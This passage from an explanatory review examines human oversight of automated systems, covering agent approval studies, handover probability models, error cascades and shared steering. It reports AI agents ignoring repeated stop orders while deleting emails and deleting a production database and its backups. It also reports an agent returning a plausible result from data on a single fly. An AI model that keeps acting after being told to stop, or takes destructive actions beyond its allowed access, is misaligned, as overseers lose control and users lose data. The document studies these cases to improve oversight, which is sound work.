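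Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, about everyday matters, and had just practised judging examples. They should have stopped more than a third of the actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The experiments on rare targets would predict a gap in this direction. Real programmers are more like Anthropic's testers in this respect, because most of what their agents request is harmless.

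Yan also tested whether people do better when they decide in advance. Another group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who had set no rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, a person had approved 133 on the spot.

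### A right answer from the wrong method

Some errors leave no sign that even an attentive supervisor could notice. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, follows a computational biology team that tests coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The scientists ran the agents, then examined the results and records.

In one task, the agent had data on how fruit flies moved while a light went on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the group. Its answer fell within the accepted margin, and the team at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used data from only one fly, whose speed happened to be close to the group's average.

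Another error came from moving data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label could end up one video frame away from the movement it described, yet the program ran without errors and the graph looked plausible. A user watching the agent work would have had no obvious reason to interrupt. A low interruption rate can therefore mean that the work is good, that nobody is watching, or that the mistakes don't show up in what people are watching.

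Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. They find that developers mostly supply ways to intervene, such as a pause button, and neglect the knowledge and visibility users need to decide when to press it. Showing users more of the record doesn't solve this. In one study they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages while the agents are still working would be harder than reading them afterwards.

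The lab's researchers had found better cues for some tasks. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a scientist can see at once from a graph of the two whether the analysis has gone badly wrong, though not whether it is off by one frame. The choice of check also mattered in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with agents whose output contained hidden defects. In 23 cases people made generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or telling the agent to check its work. Their oversight improved in a second round because they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better, not because they checked more often.

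The fieldwork covers only one team, so it can't show how common such errors are. The team were specialists who had set the tasks and knew roughly what the answers should be, so most users would find it harder to spot the errors.

### When the user steps in and the agent carries on

Supervision can also fail after the user has noticed a problem. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They classed 42 as "intervention or handoff failure", in which a person recognises a problem and tries to stop the system or transfer control to a human, but does not regain control. The system was leading the task in 17 of these cases, and many of the others involved chatbots that continued unwanted behaviour after users objected. The incidents came from two public databases, so the counts don't measure how often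 such failures happen.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a home computer and took instructions through a messaging app. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to make room, and by her account it lost the instruction to wait in the process.

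Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced Yue's account and described the screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete emails. Yue ran to the computer and "killed all the processes on the host", as she wrote in a message that appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By then, according to Wang and colleagues, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

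Yue was paying attention and responded within minutes, so neither fatigue nor overreliance explains why she couldn't stop the deletions. Her original instruction and her orders to stop were messages that worked only if the agent followed them. Ending the processes worked because it did not depend on the agent following instructions, but she could not do it from her phone. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness elsewhere. The controls that finally worked were usually outside the interface people used to give the agent orders.

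Sometimes even a working stop button would come too late. In another of their cases, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. By comparison, Mercedes-Benz gave its Level 3 drivers ten seconds to take over after an alarm. The agent was using an access key that was meant for managing web addresses but also permitted deletion. A key with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss without anyone having to notice what the agent was doing.

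## Models that combine the limits of both sides

Most studies measure only one side, such as how often a person misses a hazard or how often a machine fails to ask for help. The safety of a handover depends on both sides, and a probability model can combine them. Even a very small model shows which improvements matter most.

### One situation that the machine cannot handle

Suppose that a car driving itself reaches a situation its software cannot handle. The handover can fail in two ways. The software may miss the problem and make no takeover request, and the driver may not notice unaided. Or the software may make the request, and the driver may not recover in time. Let m be the chance that the software misses the problem, d the chance that the driver notices a missed problem in time, and r the chance that a requested takeover fails. Then

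chance of failure = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)r

The values in this example are invented. If the software misses 5% of problems, a watching driver catches half of those, and 2% of requested takeovers fail, the first part is 2.5% (half of 5%) and the second is 1.9% (2% of the remaining 95%), for a total of 4.4%. A driver who may look away will hardly ever notice an unannounced problem, so d is about zero and the total rises to 6.9%.

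If the car has a minimal risk manoeuvre that rescues 90% of failed takeovers, the part of the risk due to them falls from 1.9% to 0.19% for the driver who may look away, and the total falls to about 5.2%. Nearly all of that comes from cases where the software doesn't recognise that a takeover is needed. The manoeuvre can't reduce these cases, because the same software would have to start it.

| Change | Failures per 10,000 situations, driver watching | Failures per 10,000 situations, driver may look away |
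|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 690 |
| Software misses half as many problems | 320 | 445 |
| Half as many requested takeovers fail | 345 | 595 |
| Fallback rescues 90% of failed takeovers | 269 | 519 |

With these values, the fallback helps most when the driver is watching, and better recognition helps most when the driver may look away. Better recognition usually comes with more false alarms, and drivers who are used to false alarms may respond late. Halving the missed problems would still be worthwhile for the driver who may look away, unless it raised the share of failed takeovers from 2% to more than 4.5%.

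The model shows which quantities matter but doesn't give their values. The chance that the software misses a problem is especially hard to measure, because logs from cars and coding agents don't record the requests for human help that the software should have made but didn't.

The fallback's success rate is easier to test, but it varies with the circumstances. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes changing the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, which rates hazards partly by how likely a driver is to control them. For cars without a driver to rely on, the paper would instead rate how likely the car is to reach a safe state by itself in the time available. It adds that a success rate is evidence only if the manufacturer also states the driving conditions, the type of fault, the manoeuvre and the time allowed. For example,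 if four-fifths of the tests were on roads with a hard shoulder, a 90% rate could mean 98% on those roads and 58% elsewhere.

### When both sides miss the same cases

In the formula, d is the share of the software's missed problems that the driver catches. It may be much lower than the share of all hazards that the driver catches. The stopped Honda in San Antonio, for example, was hard for both the Ford's sensors and its driver to recognise.

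*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), which argues for testing people and AI systems together, gives an example that multiplies the error rates of a person and an AI system. The person finds 80% of hazards and the AI system finds 60%. Both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of hazards, so the pair finds 92%, 12 percentage points more than the person alone. The paper notes that this gain depends on the person being willing to check and act on what the AI system flags, and on the two making unrelated mistakes.

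Suppose instead that half of the hazards are easy for people and half are hard. People miss 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, which is still 20% on average. The AI system misses 40% on average in every row of this invented example, but the pair's results differ widely between rows.

| AI system | Misses among hazards easy for people | Misses among hazards hard for people | Both miss |
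|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles with the same hazards as people | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Does equally well on both | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| Struggles with the hazards people find easy | 70% | 10% | 3.5% |

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this problem for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. The chance that the person and the software both miss a cancer is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how much they tend to find the same cases difficult. In the table, the covariance is 4.5 percentage points in the first row, zero in the second and minus 4.5 in the third. A designer may therefore do better with a weaker program that finds the cancers people miss than with a stronger one that finds the cancers people would find anyway.

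This calculation still assumes that the reader searches the X-ray without being influenced by the software. Strigini and his co-authors doubted that readers would do so, even when told to look at the film first. They therefore proposed a second model, which makes no such assumption:

P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(human fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

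The vertical bar means "given that". The two conditional chances can be very different. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a mammography experiment in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Researchers can measure both chances in a trial, but the values may not hold in a clinic. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers are far more common in trials than in screening, where they make up under 1% of cases, and that people miss more when targets are rare.

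*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI models to write and test software, argues that a person's independence from a machine weakens with exposure and that designers have to protect it. It recommends that people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, that supervisors insert known errors to keep reviewers alert, and that people regularly practise without help. A radiologist may have time to record a judgment first, but a driver does not.

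### More reliable machines and less capable people

A more reliable machine meets fewer situations it can't handle. But people trust it more, watch it less and get less practice, so they deal with a smaller share of those situations. Whether the person and machine together become safer depends on which change is larger. The figures below are invented, and in each column the software misses 5% of the problems.

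| | Original system | Modest upgrade | Large upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations the machine can't handle, per million km | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Missed problems that the driver catches | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Requested takeovers that fail | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of situations that end in failure | 4.4% | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| Failures per million km | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The modest upgrade makes the pair less safe because the situations become 30% rarer, but the driver's chance of failing in each one rises by 77%. With a driver who had declined this much, the upgrade would have had to cut the situations from 100 to below 56 to make the pair safer. The large upgrade does make the pair safer, even though the driver declines further.

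If the new machine meets fewer than 4.4 situations per million km that it can't handle, the pair is safer than before even if the driver fails every time. Below that rate, the new machine alone fails less often than the old machine and its driver did together.

Laboratory results suggest that the gain from rarer errors usually outweighs the loss of attention. In Wolfe's search experiment, people missed a larger share of targets when they were rare, but far fewer targets in total. The experiment was too short to measure loss of skill, which would also affect the share of takeovers that fail.

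*The Institutional Window* includes a formula for skill, which it credits to Singh and others. It gives the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here γ is how fast skill fades, φ is how fast people learn, and π is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong. If people learn five times as fast as they forget, they must do 50% of the cases themselves when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 80% when it is wrong 5% of the time, and 95% when it is wrong 1% of the time. For radiology, the paper puts this share above 90%, which would remove most of the reason for buying the AI.

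The formula gives this result because it counts only the AI's failures as chances to learn. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and later sees the biopsy result gets practice whether or not the AI would have been right. If ordinary practice maintains skill, a fixed number of unaided cases might be enough however good the AI becomes. Airlines that encourage pilots to fly some approaches by hand are relying on such practice to maintain skill. The formula is still useful because it shows that researchers would need to measure how much people learn from cases that the AI would have handled correctly.

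### Errors that lead to more errors

The models so far treat each situation separately, as does the threshold rule, which weighs the downsides of acting against those of asking. But a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file and then base its reasoning on the result. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) built a model in which errors make further errors more likely.

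They represent the errors as a Hawkes process, a mathematical model of events that set off other events. At any moment, the expected rate of errors is a constant baseline plus a contribution from each past error, which fades with time. Suppose each error leads on average to 0.5 further errors. Those lead to 0.25 more, and so on, so each original error results in an average of two errors, including itself. If checking halves this spread, the total falls to about 1.3. In this model, checking can stop errors from causing others, but it can't prevent the original errors.

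A supervisor in the model chooses between two modes. In one, the human directs the work with the AI's help and decides how much effort to spend on checking. In the other, the AI works alone with minimal automatic checks. Human work and checking cost more than AI work, and every switch between modes adds a further cost. The model also penalises unstable progress. The supervisor controls only how soon a switch is likely to happen, not its exact moment, so the model doesn't cover emergency stops.

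To test whether errors cluster, the researchers used recorded sessions of coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They kept 163 sessions from five software projects and marked two kinds of error: false claims about the project and invalid actions. In one session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, after inspecting code that contained the step.

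The researchers fitted their model to 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. Using information about earlier errors improved the model's predictions of when errors would occur. It raised the log-likelihood by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which makes the record about 21% more probable for each error. However, only eight of the 78 sessions had more than one error. An earlier test on 26 sessions had found a smaller gain that could have been chance, and the researchers call the whole analysis exploratory. Predictions also improved in a second set of 950 benchmark runs, where the researchers predicted failures from one decision to the next.

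Clustering doesn't prove that one error causes another, because a hard task may also produce several errors. The comparison model controlled for the project, the AI model and session length, but not for task difficulty. A supervisor who corrects the first error prevents later ones if errors spread, but does little to prevent them if the task is simply hard. Even then, the first error is a reason to watch more closely.

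The researchers had no data on what happens when people take over, so they tested supervision in a simulation. A program learned by trial and error when to switch modes. The score combines progress, costs and instability, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the human in control |
|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
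| Learned, knows when recent errors occurred | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, knows only how many errors occurred | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | |
| Human throughout | | −96.0 |

Switching did better than keeping either the human or the AI in charge throughout, but only if the program had data on when errors had occurred. The best policy was also very sensitive to cost. When the simulation started with the AI in control, raising the fixed cost of human work from 25% below its standard value to 25% above it cut the human's share of the time in control from 76% to 14%, and the average number of errors rose from 5.1 to 6.2. Doubling the switching fee made each run more likely to stay in its starting mode. A company that copied the policy without measuring its own costs could therefore supervise far too much or far too little.

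Yan and colleagues state that their model assumes the supervisor sees every error as soon as it occurs. They suggest that delays in noticing errors could let them build up before a takeover, which would make continuous supervision more valuable. The fruit-fly analysis that used data from only one fly was an error that a supervisor could miss, because the answer looked right. In the simulation, a quiet period is a sign that the danger has faded and the AI can have control back, but when errors are hidden, it may mean only that nobody has found them yet.

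The human in the model is also expensive but dependable and never loses track of the project while the AI works. In practice, someone who returns after an hour of the agent's edits may need a long time to understand them. Including that delay in the model would make late takeovers less useful and might favour shorter periods of AI control.

### Taking turns or steering together

These models all assume that either the human or the machine is in control. De Winter and colleagues debate whether drivers should instead share control continuously. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, in which drivers feel the automation's guidance as gentle forces on the steering wheel or accelerator and can correct it without switching the automation off. In one simulator experiment, the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared the steering stayed in their lane, while all those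 who had left it to the automation ran off the road.

De Winter replies that this kind of failure at such a moment is rare and that the everyday benefits of sharing control are small. On a narrow simulated road, shared steering reduced the average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 cm, and drivers used the help to drive faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. Sharing control can also cause conflicts, for example when the car starts to change lanes and the driver wants to stay in the same lane. If the steering forces are too weak to feel, drivers may not know whether the system is on.

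De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. The automation sometimes steered correctly and sometimes steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumed that real automation would steer correctly in 99% of emergencies and estimated the collisions in 1,000 of them:

| Who steers | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared, with strong forces from the car | 55 |
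| Shared, with weak forces from the car | 228 |

The automation is wrong in only 10 of the 1,000 emergencies, so in at least 45 of the 55 collisions and 218 of the 228, it is steering correctly and the driver's input causes the crash. Sharing control reduces collisions only if drivers correct the automation's errors more often than they disrupt its correct actions, and here there are only 10 errors to correct. De Winter maintains that automation alone would still do better than shared control if it were wrong in a quarter of emergencies.

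The estimate doesn't settle the wider question, because people are unusually bad at emergency steering. In ordinary lane-keeping, a driver rarely spoils a correct action, so even rare rescues could be worthwhile. Abbink wants to exclude emergency systems from the debate because they do what drivers cannot. De Winter objects that this removes the best example of successful automation.

Petermeijer, the third participant, thinks the choice between taking turns and sharing control depends on how much warning the car can give. Taking turns is reasonable on a motorway when drivers have plenty of time to take over. In a city, nobody knows in advance how much time there will be, so drivers should share control or at least keep their hands near the wheel. On a test track, Petermeijer and others had a car pass very close to a parked one. Drivers who took turns with the automation switched it off,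 while those who shared control had to push against the wheel but preferred this. Petermeijer also points out that there is little evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel keep their minds on the road, the main benefit claimed for sharing.

Abbink argues that drivers should share control with the automation as long as they are responsible for the car. Abbink accepts the driver and the automation taking turns once the manufacturer takes responsibility for what the car does while the automation is active. By this standard, hands-free Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise are the wrong design, because the driver is responsible but does none of the steering while the system is active.

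### Keeping imperfect tools out of serious decisions

A stricter view is that neither arrangement is safe enough where mistakes are serious. Experts as well as beginners defer to machines that are nearly always right, and training does little to prevent it. On this view, the dangerous machines are reliable enough that people trust them, but not reliable enough to justify that trust. A machine should therefore not take over a high-stakes decision until it is much better at it than people are. At that point close checking hardly matters, just as drivers don't need to monitor an automatic gearbox.

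People who hold this view accept two alternatives to waiting. An obviously weak tool can be useful if it has information that people lack, because people who know it is poor keep thinking for themselves. Designers can also divide the work, giving the machine only the parts it does almost perfectly and leaving the rest to people. In 2018, New Zealand's public accident insurer planned a system like this, in which software could accept simple claims but not reject any, and staff would decide the rest. A mistake by the software could not deny payment to someone who deserved it, but could lead the insurer to pay a claim it should have refused.

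The comparison of upgrades supports part of this view. Where a person previously worked alone, a machine that fails less often than that person is certain to reduce failures, however careless its supervisor becomes. But the rule would also block the large upgrade, which more than halved failures even though the machine alone would have failed more often than the original pair. The rule would therefore allow harm that useful but imperfect machines would have prevented. A regulator could avoid some of this harm by allowing a limited trial and measuring how much people's performance declines. The trial would have to last months for the decline to show.
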